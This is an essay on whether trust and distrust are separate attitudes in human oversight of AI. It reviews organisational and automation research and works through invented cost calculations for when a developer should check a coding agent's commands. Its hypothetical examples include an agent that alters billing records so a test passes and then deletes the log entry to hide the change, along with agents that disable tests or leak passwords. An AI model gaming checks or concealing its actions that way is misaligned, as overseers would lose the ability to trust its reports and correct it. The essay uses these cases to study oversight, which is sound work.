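# Trust and distrust as separate attitudes in the human oversight of AI

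## What overseers of AI do, and what trust, distrust and calibration mean

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means noticing and correcting an AI system's errors or misconduct while people use it. The overseer may be a loan officer who sees a computed credit score, or a programmer whose software assistant writes and runs code. Research on oversight takes much of its vocabulary, including "trust" and "distrust", from older studies of autopilots and factory controllers and from management research on trust between colleagues. Writers use these two words in several senses, which lead to different advice for the overseer.

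A developer is supervising a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read files, edit them and run commands on the developer's own machine. The developer has asked the agent to fix a failing test in a billing system. Before running each command, the agent shows it to the developer and waits for a yes or a no. The first dozen requests are routine, such as listing the files in a folder, opening one or running the test again. The thirteenth is to delete a folder. Its name suggests that it holds temporary files, and it probably does, but the developer would have to look inside to be sure.

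The developer has to decide whether to use the agent for this job, since repairing the test by hand is also possible, and how closely to check it. The developer could read every command, read only the ones that delete or send something, or press yes each time. One decision does not determine the other, so a developer can hand over the whole repair and still read every line, or hand over one trivial chore and read nothing. In everyday advice, however, to "trust the agent more" usually means both to use it more and to check it less.

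Engineers and regulators call this kind of arrangement a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve what the system does or can stop it. The term applies however carefully the person checks, so a developer who presses yes thirteen times without reading is as much in the loop as one who opens the folder first.

### An attitude, a behaviour and a property

The most widely used definition of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control them. Being willing to take a risk is different from taking it. A manager may be willing to let an employee handle an important account, but runs no risk until the employee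 has the account.

Mayer and colleagues meant that definition to cover trust in parties who seem to act of their own will. In their example, a farmer who plants a field takes a risk on the weather but does not trust it. Lee and See (2004) applied the idea to machines in *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people use automatic systems. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose.

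Some philosophers think it is a category mistake to speak of trusting a machine. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute. One side holds that people merely rely on machines, and that genuine trust exists only between persons because only a person can betray someone. It makes little sense, for example, to feel betrayed by a car. This objection counts against attributing goodwill to a machine, but trust as Lee and See describe it still applies, because an overseer has expectations of the system and stands to lose if they turn out wrong.

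Reliance, by contrast, is behaviour. People rely on a system when they use its output or let it act, whatever they think of it. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) describes a physician who delegates a prediction to a medical AI and then accepts the result. Lee and See place trust and reliance on a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the system feed an attitude, the attitude feeds an intention, and the intention leads to an action if circumstances allow. Any link can fail; for example, an operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it but lack the time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

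How much an overseer lets an AI do also depends on the stakes. Mayer and colleagues propose that people compare their trust with the risk they see, and act only when the trust is greater. So the developer might let the agent run freely on a disposable copy of the billing system but keep it away from the live one, while holding the same opinion of the agent.

Trustworthiness is a property of the system, consisting of whatever would justify trusting it. For trust between people, Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence (wanting to do the truster good) and integrity (keeping to principles the truster accepts). Lee and See's counterparts for a machine are performance, process (how it works) and purpose (whether people are using it for what its designers intended). People's attitudes may not match a system's trustworthiness. Peters and Visser (2023) write in *The Importance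 of Distrust in AI* that not everyone will trust even the most trustworthy model, and that people often trust an untrustworthy one.

Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can each occur without the other two, as an example of three developers shows. The first trusts an agent that makes frequent mistakes, believing it to be excellent, but does not rely on it today because the job is a two-line change that is quicker to type than to describe. The second has the same poor agent and a low opinion of it, but relies on it because the employer requires it and the deadline is tonight. The third has a newer agent that makes very few mistakes, but distrusts it after a bad week with an earlier version and writes everything by hand, so gets no benefit from its trustworthiness.

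Other research describes behaviour like the second developer's. Mayer and colleagues noted that people cooperate with colleagues they do not trust when controls are strong or alternatives are lacking, and Benk and colleagues report "reliance without trust" as a recognised category for AI. Asking overseers how much they trust a system may therefore be a poor guide to what they do with it. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies and found only one that deliberately exposed people to AI errors and then followed their behaviour. In that experiment, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. One experiment is weak support for a general rule, but the result is what one would expect if attitude and behaviour are separate.

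### Calibration as a single line

Most guidance for overseers recommends calibrating trust, which means matching it to what the system deserves. The standard graph of calibration, by Lee and See, plots a person's trust in the automation against its capability, with a diagonal line showing where the two match. Points above the line represent overtrust, which leads to misuse, and points below it represent trust that falls short of capability, which leads to disuse.

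The terms misuse and disuse come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to failures of monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is the refusal of help that the automation could have given. Lee and See's examples come from well before language models. Pilots who trusted an autopilot did not take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in after the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

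Misuse and disuse describe how a person treats a system over time. For single outputs, the clearer terms are over-reliance, which is accepting a wrong output, and under-reliance, which is rejecting a right one. Researchers don't use such terms consistently. In Lee and See's graph, "overtrust" is an attitude, trusting a system more than its capability warrants. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (Visser, Peters and colleagues, 2023), a survey of studies on AI and on systems that explain their outputs, uses the same word for relying on a system when it would be wrong to do so.

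Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its risks call for, so that its failures go unnoticed when they happen. It can be present before anything has gone wrong. Suppose the developer approves fifty commands unread and all fifty are harmless. The developer has not over-relied on the agent, because there was no wrong output to accept. But an agent that can delete folders needs more checking than that, and the developer will approve the fifty-first command unread too.

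Lee and See added two further requirements that make the single line less crude than it looks. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular function or moment rather than to the system as a whole.

An invented example shows why specificity matters. Suppose the agent proposes 50 edits to test files, of which 96 percent are right, and 50 changes to the database, of which 60 percent are right. It is right on 78 of the 100. A developer who expects 78 percent of everything to be right is perfectly calibrated on average, but too suspicious of the test edits and far too trusting of the database changes. Mayer and colleagues made the same point when they said that the question "Do you trust them?" is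 incomplete until one adds "to do what?"

Visser and colleagues describe a difficulty that the line leaves for the overseer even when specificity is good. Raising trust is a sensible cure for disuse, because disuse is a shortage of willingness to rely. Lowering trust is a less suitable cure for over-reliance, because it reduces reliance on right and wrong outputs alike. Suppose that 5 of 100 commands are harmful, and that a warning makes the developer refuse 20 of the 100 without getting any better at telling which are harmful. On average, the developer will stop one harmful command and 19 good ones, and let the other four harmful ones through. The developer lacked a way of finding reasons to refuse those five in particular. Visser and colleagues argue that a theory of trust alone doesn't explain that ability, so they turn to distrust.

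### Two meanings of "do not trust this output"

Suppose the developer's company now circulates a memo telling staff not to trust the agent's output. One reader takes this to mean that the output might be right or wrong and nobody is vouching for it, so the developer should not build on it until something else confirms it. Another reader takes it to mean that the output may well do damage, and checks for deleted folders, tests that pass because the agent switched them off, and passwords copied into log files. The first reader has no expectation of the agent, while the second expects it to do something bad.

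Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, define distrust of an AI system as refusing to be vulnerable to it because one believes that it may act against one's interest. An absence of trust is only the lack of a belief. In management research on contracts, Lumineau (2017) also holds that a lack of trust need not signify distrust. Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, associate low trust with hesitancy and an unsure assessment of the other party, and high distrust with fear, scepticism and vigilance.

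Lee and See's graph has no separate place for the second reader. It uses "distrust" for the region below the diagonal, where trust is lower than the system's capability warrants. Distrust in this sense is by definition a mistake, so someone who rightly expects harm from a dangerous system falls outside that region. As Jacovi and colleagues define it, distrust can be well founded or badly founded, just as trust can.

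In a case from Paaßen and colleagues, a health insurer uses an AI system to score each customer's risk of future illness, then raises premiums or declines cover based on the score. Independent agencies have certified that the system meets every requirement. A customer may still have good reason to distrust it, because the customer cannot see how the system reaches its scores and the insurer earns more when they are high. More certificates of technical quality would not address this worry about whom the system serves, so it would be odd to describe the customer as merely lacking confidence.

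How researchers classify monitoring matters in practice for overseers, because watching is most of their job. Mayer and colleagues advise researchers measuring risk-taking to treat monitoring as a sign of its absence and reverse the score. By that rule, a developer who gives the agent the whole billing repair and reads every command looks much like one who gives it less of the work. The rule doesn't separate deciding how closely to check the agent from deciding how far to depend on it.

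Lewicki, McAllister and Bies (1998) proposed in *Trust and Distrust* that trust and distrust are separate scales, so a person can have high trust and high distrust towards the same party at once. If that is true of people and AI systems, the developer could become more alert to harmful commands without becoming less willing to use the agent's good work. Advice to overseers would then have to recommend a level of trust and a level of distrust, instead of the single level it recommends now.

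## The theory that trust and distrust are two dimensions, and the case against it

Most researchers have treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so that trusting a colleague less means distrusting that colleague more. In 1998 Lewicki and colleagues, writing about people who work together, proposed a separate scale for each. They drew on research on ambivalence, the state of having positive and negative feelings about the same thing at once. They argued that if a person can both like and dislike a colleague, it may also be possible to both trust and distrust one.

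They defined trust as "confident positive expectations regarding another's conduct" and distrust as confident negative expectations regarding it. Someone who has no idea how a colleague will behave has neither attitude.

Lewicki and colleagues also attached feelings and behaviour to both ends of each scale. People with high trust feel hope, faith and confidence, and they act with assurance and take the initiative. People with low trust lack those feelings and are passive or hesitant. People with high distrust feel fear, scepticism and cynicism, and are wary and watchful. People with low distrust lack those feelings and do little monitoring. Saunders, Dietz and Thornhill (2014) point out that "low" here means the absence of a feeling, not a small amount of it. Their paper, *Trust and distrust: Polar opposites, or independent but co-existing?*, reports a later test in which council employees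 sorted cards with feelings written on them.

### The four combinations

In the 1998 theory, trust and distrust can each be high or low, which gives four combinations. Adler (2007), in *Swift Trust and Distrust in Strategic Partnering Relationships*, lists what is associated with each one in the theory.

Low trust with low distrust is the attitude of casual acquaintances, who are polite and depend on each other for very little. Two employees who know each other only from the lift have this attitude, as does a developer who has just installed a new coding agent and not yet given it any work. Lewicki and colleagues expected people to leave this state as they learned more about the other party.

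High trust with low distrust comes from repeated good experiences and shared values. An accountant who has closed the books with the same colleague for ten years may sign off the colleague's figures without opening the spreadsheet. Similarly, a developer may let a formatting tool tidy every file without ever checking the changes.

People with low trust and high distrust assume that the other party has harmful motives and try to act against it before it can harm them. A buyer who believes that a supplier lied about the last delivery may demand heavy penalties in the next contract. A developer who has seen an agent copy a password into a log file, and who expects little useful work from it, may cut off its network access. Lewicki and colleagues thought that people in this state would find it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to manage their dependence on each other.

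The disputed combination is high trust with high distrust. Adler lists its motto as "trust but verify". People in this state pursue opportunities while continually monitoring the risks. For example, two carmakers may design an engine together while competing for the same customers, so their engineers share the drawings for that engine and lock away all the others. In the AI example, a developer gives the agent the billing repair, confident that it will fix the failing test, but reads each command because some will probably do damage.

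Adler used a business simulation in which fifty student teams, each assigned one of the four combinations in advance, worked on a contract between a construction firm and a design company. Teams with low trust and low distrust added needless requirements to the contract, such as a survey of the housing market in other cities. Teams with high trust and low distrust spent little time revising it. People can evidently understand the four descriptions and act on them. But because Adler assigned the combinations, the exercise could not show whether people arrive at high trust and high distrust on their own.

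Lewicki and colleagues suspected that people routinely trust and distrust the same person at once. A colleague may be a co-author, a rival for promotion and a friend, and each role gives separate reasons for trust or distrust. People also find more reasons within each role as they get to know each other. Lewicki and colleagues thought that high trust with high distrust might be the most common state in working relationships with many such facets, and that researchers had probably overestimated how often people have high trust and low distrust.

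The two-dimensional theory was a conjecture. In *Trust dynamics and repair*, a 2017 interview with Nicole Gillespie, Lewicki recalled a reviewer who thought the premise was wrong and the model was a house of cards. Nobody had data at the time to argue either side. Lewicki added that very few studies since then had examined trust and distrust together.

### Luhmann on complexity, Sitkin and Roth on values

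Part of the idea goes back to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who asked in 1979 how people cope when others might do almost anything and nobody can plan for every possibility. Trust leaves fewer possibilities to plan for, because a trusting person disregards bad conduct. Distrust also makes the future more manageable, because a distrustful person treats some particular bad conduct as likely and prepares for it. A developer who trusts an AI agent not to delete files makes no plans for deletion, while one who distrusts it on this point makes a backup. McKnight and Chervany, who reviewed the literature in 2001, thought that distrust only partly solves the problem, since the distrustful person still needs a way to deal with the bad conduct.

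Guo, Lumineau and Lewicki (2017), in *Revisiting the Foundations of Organizational Distrust*, quote Luhmann's remark that "trust and distrust can be increased side by side". Luhmann's account supports the two-dimensional theory less clearly than this quotation suggests. Saunders and colleagues observe that if trust and distrust are opposites that do the same job, as his account can also imply, people are unlikely to have both in one relationship. Trust and distrust also exclude each other when they concern a single act. The developer, for example, cannot both disregard the possibility of deletion and prepare for it. So if trust and distrust do increase together, they must concern different things that the other party might do.

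Sitkin and Roth (1993), in *Explaining the Limited Effectiveness of Legalistic "Remedies" for Trust/Distrust*, distinguished trust from distrust differently. They asked why companies that lack trust so often adopt formal rules and contracts, and why these so often fail to restore it. They defined trust as a belief in someone's competence at a specific task in specific circumstances, and distrust as a belief that someone's values or motives will lead them to behave unacceptably in every situation (quoted in Bigley and Pearce, 1998, *Straining for Shared Meaning in Organization Science*).

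An employee who misses deadlines therefore loses trust only about deadlines, but one who seems to have the wrong values comes under suspicion in every area. Formal rules help with deadlines because they can specify what must happen and when. They do nothing about a clash of values, and according to Guo and colleagues, Sitkin and Roth thought rules could make it worse by putting more distance between the people involved.

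One can apply Sitkin and Roth's distinction to a capable AI system whose aims are in doubt, although they were not writing about AI. Suppose the coding agent has repaired 200 tests in a row, which is good evidence that it can repair tests. The developer then discovers that in one repair the agent altered the billing records to make the test pass and deleted the log entry that showed the change. The developer may still expect the next repair to work. But further successful repairs will not remove the new worry, because an agent that conceals its mistakes would also build up a long record of apparent success. The worry also extends to jobs where nothing has gone wrong, such as writing documentation. A rule against editing the billing records would prevent that one act but would not reduce the general doubt.

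The evidence is mixed on which qualities affect trust and which affect distrust. Guo and colleagues cite Russell Hardin (2004), who held that doubts about a partner's competence amount only to a lack of trust, while doubts about the partner's intentions amount to distrust. Hardin's view agrees with Sitkin and Roth's. Guo and colleagues also cite Cho (2006), who reported nearly the reverse, that goodwill did more to create trust than to prevent distrust, while competence did the opposite. Sitkin and Roth also describe reliability and shared values in their abstract as two dimensions of trust, which is not quite the same as treating distrust as a separate dimension.

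### Three models

Guo and colleagues, who include Lewicki and so are not neutral, sort the views in the literature into three models. Their classification is useful because it separates two claims that are easy to confuse.

The simplest model puts trust and distrust on one scale with no neutral zone, so low trust is the same as high distrust. Bernard Barber's 1983 definition of distrust was his definition of trust with the word "not" inserted. On this model, the developer who installed an agent this morning and does not yet trust it distrusts it.

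The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (2004) kept the single scale but put a neutral zone in the middle, where a person neither trusts nor distrusts. If the scale runs from −5 for firm distrust to +5 for firm trust, the developer with the new agent is at 0, and a developer who has caught an agent copying passwords is at −4. On this scale, distrust can shrink without trust replacing it. If the passwords turn out to be dummies that a colleague planted for a test, the second developer may move from −4 to 0 and stay there.

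Lewicki and colleagues' model has separate scales for trust and distrust. If each runs from 0 to 5, developers in the four combinations might score 0 for trust and 0 for distrust, 4 and 0, 0 and 4, and 4 and 4. On the single scale with a neutral zone, the first three would score 0, +4 and −4. The fourth would have to score 0, the same as the developer who has no opinion of the agent.

As Jacovi, Miller and colleagues argued, a person who withholds trust from an AI system differs from one who expects harm from it, but a single scale can represent that difference if it has a neutral zone between trust and distrust. The case for a second scale depends mainly on whether some people are high in both, and on whether trust and distrust have different causes and effects.

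### The case for a single scale

Bigley and Pearce reported that many researchers regarded trust and distrust as mutually exclusive, and later writers often cite them for that view. They themselves doubted that any one definition of trust could serve every purpose, and thought a disagreement over definitions mattered only when both sides were trying to explain the same thing. The failure of formal rules to restore trust might be such a case, and they wanted researchers to test the two views against each other on it. By that standard, a separate scale for distrust has to explain something a single scale cannot.

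In 2007, Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who had written the 1995 definition of trust together, rejected the theory that trust and distrust are two dimensions. They wrote that they could find "no credible evidence" that a separate concept of distrust was viable, and that distrust was the same thing as a complete lack of trust.

Critics of the two-dimension theory mainly argue that trust is specific to particular domains. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a colleague who does excellent research but is a disorganised speaker. A manager may trust this colleague with a study but be reluctant to let them present it to senior executives. A single scale can describe this apparent mix of trust and distrust if the manager rates the colleague separately for each task, perhaps +4 for research and −4 for presenting. Schoorman, Mayer and Davis thought it unlikely that anyone would both trust and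 distrust a person in general, or could continue to do so.

Lewicki's own examples support this objection, because in each one the trust concerns one task and the distrust another. The 2006 review by Lewicki and colleagues describes someone who trusts a spouse to look after the children but not to drive the sports car, because the spouse has little experience with a manual gearbox. In the 2017 interview, Lewicki trusts his wife with the children but not to tidy his office, where she might mistake a research paper in progress for rubbish. The 2006 review even recommends that people who are asked whether they trust someone reply "to do what?", as Mayer and colleagues had recommended in defence of a single scale.

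Schoorman, Mayer and Davis also criticised McKnight and Chervany, who had proposed separate models of trust and distrust. The critics said the models were identical except for the words "trust" and "distrust". A disposition to trust was "faith in humanity", a disposition to distrust was "suspicion of humanity", and both models included the same four beliefs about the other party. If every part of one model has its opposite in the other, a researcher who has measured a person's trust can calculate their distrust by reversing the sign of the score. The 1998 definitions, which differ by one word, are open to the same criticism.

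The complaint is a fair criticism of the definitions, but two things defined as opposites can still vary separately. A household's income is money coming in and its spending is money going out, yet nobody can calculate its spending from its income. Whether trust and distrust also vary separately is an empirical question.

### Whether domains account for everything

Probability gives the domain objection some support. A developer who thinks a command to delete a folder is 95 percent likely to be harmless must think it 5 percent likely to be harmful, and so cannot confidently expect both harm and no harm. By Lewicki and colleagues' definitions, a person therefore cannot have both high trust and high distrust about a single outcome.

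An overseer, however, usually judges work with several outcomes. A change to the billing code may fix the test and also write customers' addresses into a log file. Suppose the developer expects 95 of every 100 changes to fix their tests and 60 of the 100 to leak something. These expectations are consistent because one change can do both, and they concern the same agent doing the same job at the same time.

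A defender of the single scale can reply that fixing tests and protecting data are separate domains. But the same reply could be made about any pair of expectations, because someone can always find a difference between them and call it a difference of domain. The single scale then becomes a separate scale for each outcome, some for benefits and some for harms, and the remaining disagreement with Lewicki and colleagues is whether to group the harms together. Grouping them would be worthwhile if people who expect one kind of harm from a system also tend to expect the others, as Sitkin and Roth's account of distrust implies.

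The reply also depends on the overseer knowing which domains call for distrust. The manager knows that trouble will come at the presentation and can send someone else to speak, but the developer may not know where trouble will come. If 2 of every 100 commands are harmful and look just like the other 98, the developer can't avoid the harm by keeping one kind of work away from the agent. The developer has to watch every command, while expecting nearly all of them to be fine.

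Defenders of a single scale have a better answer here than the one about domains. Mayer and colleagues had always treated perceived risk as separate from trust. The developer may trust the agent highly and still read every command, because one deleted folder could cost the company a week of billing. In that case the stakes explain the watchfulness, and no second attitude is needed. A 2 percent chance of harm is also not a confident negative expectation, which is what Lewicki and colleagues meant by distrust. It counts as distrust only in a weaker sense, an active expectation that a system *may* do harm. High trust and high distrust can occur together much more easily in that sense than in theirs.

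The 1998 theory looks stronger when applied to feelings. Probabilities have to add up to one, so one can rise only if another falls, but a patient can be full of hope about an operation and also badly frightened of it. Since the theory puts hope on the trust scale and fear on the distrust scale, it could be right about what people feel even if it is wrong about what they expect. Saunders and colleagues suggest, though, that people may find the contradiction uncomfortable, which would give them a reason to resolve it.

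### What each side should expect to find

Trust and distrust can seem to coexist even if they lie on a single scale, and Guo and colleagues themselves describe several ways this can happen. The accountants in a firm may trust a partner whom the sales team distrusts. A firm may distrust a partner at the start of an alliance and trust it later. Someone may trust a partner's integrity but distrust its competence. A single scale can account for all of these cases if researchers apply it separately to each person, time and quality. Good evidence for two scales therefore has to come from one person judging one system at one time and for one job. The table shows which results would then favour each view.

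| What researchers look at | If there is one scale | If there are two scales |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of the same system at the same job | Nobody rates both trust and distrust high | A fair number of people rate both high |
| Causes | Whatever raises distrust lowers any trust a person has | Some things raise distrust and leave trust alone |
| Behaviour | Once trust and perceived risk are known, distrust ratings do not help to predict it | Among people with equal trust who see equal risk, the more distrustful check more |
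| Effect of a warning about harmful output | People who become more wary also become less willing to use the system | People can become more wary and remain as willing to use it |

Guo and colleagues accept that trust and distrust may be negatively correlated even if they are separate dimensions, just as taller people tend to be heavier although height and weight are different measurements. A negative correlation is therefore not enough to show that trust and distrust are a single dimension. It also matters how strong the correlation is and whether anyone is high on both.

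Some of the results that Guo and colleagues offer in support of two scales are weaker than they look. Komiak and Benbasat (2008) found that personalised recommendations from an online shopping assistant produced more trust and less distrust than impersonal ones, as one would expect if there were a single scale. Ou and Sia (2009) came closer to a real test, using invented websites. Their results supported their argument that photography tips on a camera shop's site build trust, but that leaving them out doesn't make customers suspicious. The results also supported their argument that broken links on the payment pages make customers suspicious, but that working links don't add to trust.

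Even so, a single scale with a neutral zone could produce the same pattern, if the tips move customers above 0 and the broken links move them below it. A more telling test would show each customer a site with both. If there is one scale, the good and bad impressions should largely cancel out and leave customers near 0. If there are two, customers should report both more trust and more distrust than visitors to a plain site that works.

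The choice of questionnaire can determine whether trust and distrust appear as one dimension or two. The 2006 review by Lewicki and colleagues describes a widely cited trust inventory by Cummings and Bromiley (1996), which asks respondents whether they plan to monitor the other party's compliance with an agreement. Answering yes lowers the trust score, much as Mayer and colleagues counted monitoring against risk-taking, so the inventory cannot detect the disputed combination of trust and distrust. Separate questions about trust and distrust avoid this problem, but factor analysis, which groups questions that people answer alike, may put the negatively worded questions in their own group only because of their wording.

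There is another reason that monitoring is an unreliable sign of distrust. In *Trust and Control Interrelations*, Costa and Bijlsma-Frankema describe a long dispute over whether trust and control replace each other or work together, and find no consistent evidence that trust and formal control are substitutes. In Costa's (2003) study of work teams, people who trusted their teammates more did monitor them less. That result slightly favours a single scale, but it is a tendency across teams, and some individuals may still trust their colleagues and check their work.

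Guo and colleagues also suggest studying mistakes. Trusting people tend to overlook violations, while distrustful people tend to raise false alarms. If trust and distrust form a single scale with no neutral zone, an overseer who becomes less trusting should overlook fewer violations and raise correspondingly more false alarms. Guo and colleagues instead expect an overseer who loses trust to overlook fewer violations without adding as many false alarms as one who comes to distrust the AI.

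After a warning, the developer refused 20 of 100 commands but caught only one of the five harmful ones, so the other 19 refusals were false alarms. If a warning made the developer look harder for damage but no less willing to accept good work, the developer might catch four of the five with two or three false alarms. That would be a better result, but it would not prove that distrust is a separate dimension from trust, because the warning might only have taught the developer what a harmful command looks like. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to measure the developer's trust and distrust before and after the warning, as well as count the refusals.

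## Whether it is rational to rely on a system and keep checking it

Whatever their attitude towards an AI system, overseers must decide whether to use it and whether to check its work. In decision theory, the rational choice is the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. By this standard, the decisions to use a system and to check it depend on different quantities. It can therefore be rational to give a system all of the work and still check everything it does.

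### An invented example

Suppose one company uses a coding agent called System A and another uses one called System B. The agents and figures are invented. A correct action earns the company 10. An ordinary error, such as an edit that breaks a test, costs it 20, and a severe error, such as deleting the customer database, costs it 5,000. A developer can check each action before it takes effect. The check costs 1 and catches 80 percent of errors of either kind, and a caught error does no damage.

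Systems A and B are both right 98 percent of the time. System A makes ordinary errors in 1.9 percent of its actions and severe errors in 0.1 percent. System B makes only ordinary errors.

| Average per action | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from correct actions | 9.80 | 9.80 |
| Loss from ordinary errors, if nobody checks | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Loss from severe errors, if nobody checks | 5.00 | 0 |
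| Value without checking | 4.42 | 9.40 |
| Value with checking | 7.72 | 8.72 |

System A's errors cost 5.38 per action. Checking reduces that loss to a fifth, about 1.08, but costs 1, so the company ends up with 9.80 − 1.08 − 1 = 7.72 per action. If doing without an agent is worth 0, both companies should use their agents, but only the company with System A should check its agent. Checking makes that company 3.30 per action better off, whereas it would make the company with System B 0.68 worse off.

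The same reasoning works for any figures. Let G be the average gain from correct actions, L the average loss from errors, k the loss from making a check, and c the share of errors it catches. An unchecked system is worth G − L, and a checked one is worth G − (1 − c)L − k. The difference is cL − k, so checking is worthwhile when cL is greater than k. G does not appear in this condition, so a system's usefulness does not affect whether to check it. If a correct action gained 100 instead of 10, System A would be worth 92.62 unchecked and 95.92 checked, and checking would still add 3.30.

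The condition also gives the catch rate above which checking System A is worthwhile. Setting c × 5.38 equal to 1 gives c = 1 ÷ 5.38, or about 18.6 percent, so checking is worthwhile even if the developer misses four errors in five. For System B the threshold would be 1 ÷ 0.40, or 250 percent, so even a perfect check would not be worthwhile.

These calculations assume that the developer is equally good at catching both kinds of error. Suppose the developer catches 80 percent of the ordinary errors but only 10 percent of the severe ones, because the severe ones look like routine commands. The developer still catches 76.5 percent of all System A's errors, but the check now saves only 0.80 per action and costs 1. Experiments are needed to find out how often people catch each kind of error, and an overall catch rate can hide the rate for severe errors, which matters most.

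The example also defines automation complacency more precisely. A company is complacent if it leaves System A unchecked but not if it leaves System B unchecked, even though both developers may press yes all day without reading.

The two decisions are partly linked, because some systems are worth using only if someone checks them. Suppose System C is also right 98 percent of the time but makes severe errors in 0.3 percent of its actions and ordinary errors in 1.7 percent. It loses 5.54 per action if unchecked and gains 5.73 if checked. If a manager hears that System C is dangerous and tells staff to trust it less, they may use it for half as many jobs but still not check it. That would halve the loss, whereas checking would turn it into a gain.

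### Whether one attitude is enough

A defender of the one-dimensional model can accept this arithmetic. The companies needed the probabilities of three outcomes, the value of each, and the cost and catch rate of a check, but no separate measure of distrust. A developer who believes the figures for System A will both use it and check it, based on a single set of beliefs about what it will do. This fits the position of Mayer and colleagues, who distinguished trust from perceived risk but saw no need for a separate scale of distrust.

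The same method works when the developer doesn't know which system the company has bought. Checking adds 3.30 per action with System A and wastes 0.68 with System B, so the developer should check unless at least 83 percent sure that it is System B. This rule again follows only from the probabilities and the possible gain and loss, although it looks like wariness.

The one-dimensional reply succeeds as an account of what rationality requires. Relying on a system while checking it is therefore not evidence that an overseer has separate attitudes of trust and distrust, because a person with only one attitude would do the same.

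However, the calculation covers only outcomes that someone has thought of. If it has never occurred to the developer that an agent might alter billing records to make a test pass and then delete the log entry, the developer will run the test, see that it passes and move on. A track record won't help either if the agent has never done such a thing before, or if nobody has ever checked.

Distrust could make a difference as a habit of looking for failures that no track record has shown. A developer who expects some kind of harm, without knowing which kind, may ask what else could have made the test pass and check the log. A defender of the one-dimensional view can reply that a careful person should set aside some probability for failures nobody has imagined. If that probability were 1 in 1,000 and the damage 5,000, it would justify a check by itself, just as System A's severe errors do. But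 setting aside this probability only helps the developer decide how much to check, not where to look.

The most plausible benefit of a second attitude is a higher catch rate, and the value of that depends on the system. If wariness raised a developer's catch rate from 40 to 80 percent, it would add 2.15 per action with System A. With System B it would save 0.16, which is still much less than the cost of checking.

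### Healthy distrust and warranted distrust

Peters and Visser argue that users need "healthy distrust" as well as trust. By this they mean that a user is critical of a system's outputs, with good reason, but still willing to use the system. They want methods that, for example, make chatbot users more wary of plausible text and more inclined to monitor it.

Their evidence that distrust improves thinking comes from psychology experiments that did not involve AI. Posten and Gino found that people put in a distrustful state remembered more than people in a trusting or neutral one. The proposed explanation is that trust draws attention to similarities and distrust to differences. In one of the studies, the trusting participants also accepted more misinformation. A review by Mayo describes a "distrust mindset" that brings alternative and conflicting ideas to mind. Fein found that suspicion made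 people less prone to the correspondence bias, the tendency to explain others' behavior by their character and overlook their circumstances.

An overseer could use all of these abilities. Ninety-eight harmless commands and two harmful ones may look much alike, and a test may pass for reasons other than a successful repair. But remembering more in an experiment does not show that an overseer would catch a bad command late in the afternoon. Peters and Visser acknowledge that researchers have not yet worked out what healthy distrust consists of, and that its causes and effects in AI need more study.

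"Healthy" distrust also needs a narrower definition. In their later survey, Visser and colleagues say that reliance should be prevented "if, and only if" it would be wrong to rely. By that standard, almost any attitude that achieved this would count as healthy, and so would skill at recognising harmful commands. A developer who reads every action of System B is critical of its outputs and willing to use it, as healthy distrust requires, but the reading wastes 0.68 per action. Wariness is worthwhile only until the effort of another check outweighs the damage it is likely to prevent.

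Peters and Visser raise a more practical problem with measuring trust. If a new tool helps people spot wrong outputs, their trust might fall because they now see more errors, stay the same because the tool affects only their wariness, or rise because they can now confirm which outputs are right. A questionnaire about trust could therefore give any of these results for a tool that works. Measuring distrust too would help explain the result, although counting the errors people catch would test the tool more directly.

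Jacovi and colleagues ask instead whether a person's distrust has the right cause. They hold that people trust an AI system to keep a particular "contract", a behaviour they expect of it, such as being accurate or protecting private data. Distrust is warranted if it comes from the system's inability to keep the contract. In principle, one can test this by changing the system and seeing whether the distrust changes too.

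An ugly interface might make the developer using System A suspect that the system is dangerous. The suspicion would be accurate, since System A does make severe errors, but unwarranted in the sense that fixing those errors would not remove the suspicion. An interface can also create unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite a medical tool whose interface could make doctors more confident in it without making them significantly more accurate.

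If engineers turned all of System A's severe errors into ordinary ones, they would have System B. A developer whose wariness was warranted would then relax, but one who went by overall accuracy would have no reason to, because the agent would still be right 98 percent of the time.

This kind of distrust is hard to combine with reliance, because Jacovi and colleagues treat distrust as a refusal to be vulnerable, and relying on a system normally involves some vulnerability. Their idea of separate contracts offers a solution. The developer can accept the risk that the agent will fail to fix the test, but refuse the risk that it will delete the database by reading each command before it runs. Checking lets the developer refuse only part of that risk while still using the system, since the developer in the example misses one error in five. A defender of the single scale would add that the developer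 is still using one scale and has applied it to two contracts.

### What an average record leaves out

Severe errors make up 5 percent of System A's errors but cause 93 percent of the damage. They are also so rare that System A has a 61 percent chance of completing 500 actions without one, and its record would then look like System B's.

Given the costs in the example, checking is worthwhile if severe errors occur more than about once in 5,900 actions. A company would need a very long record to rule out that rate from experience alone, because an agent with exactly that rate would still have a 5 percent chance of completing about 17,500 actions without a severe error. A developer who has approved 50 harmless commands therefore has almost no evidence about whether to stop reading commands before approving them, though they have learned a good deal about how useful the agent is.

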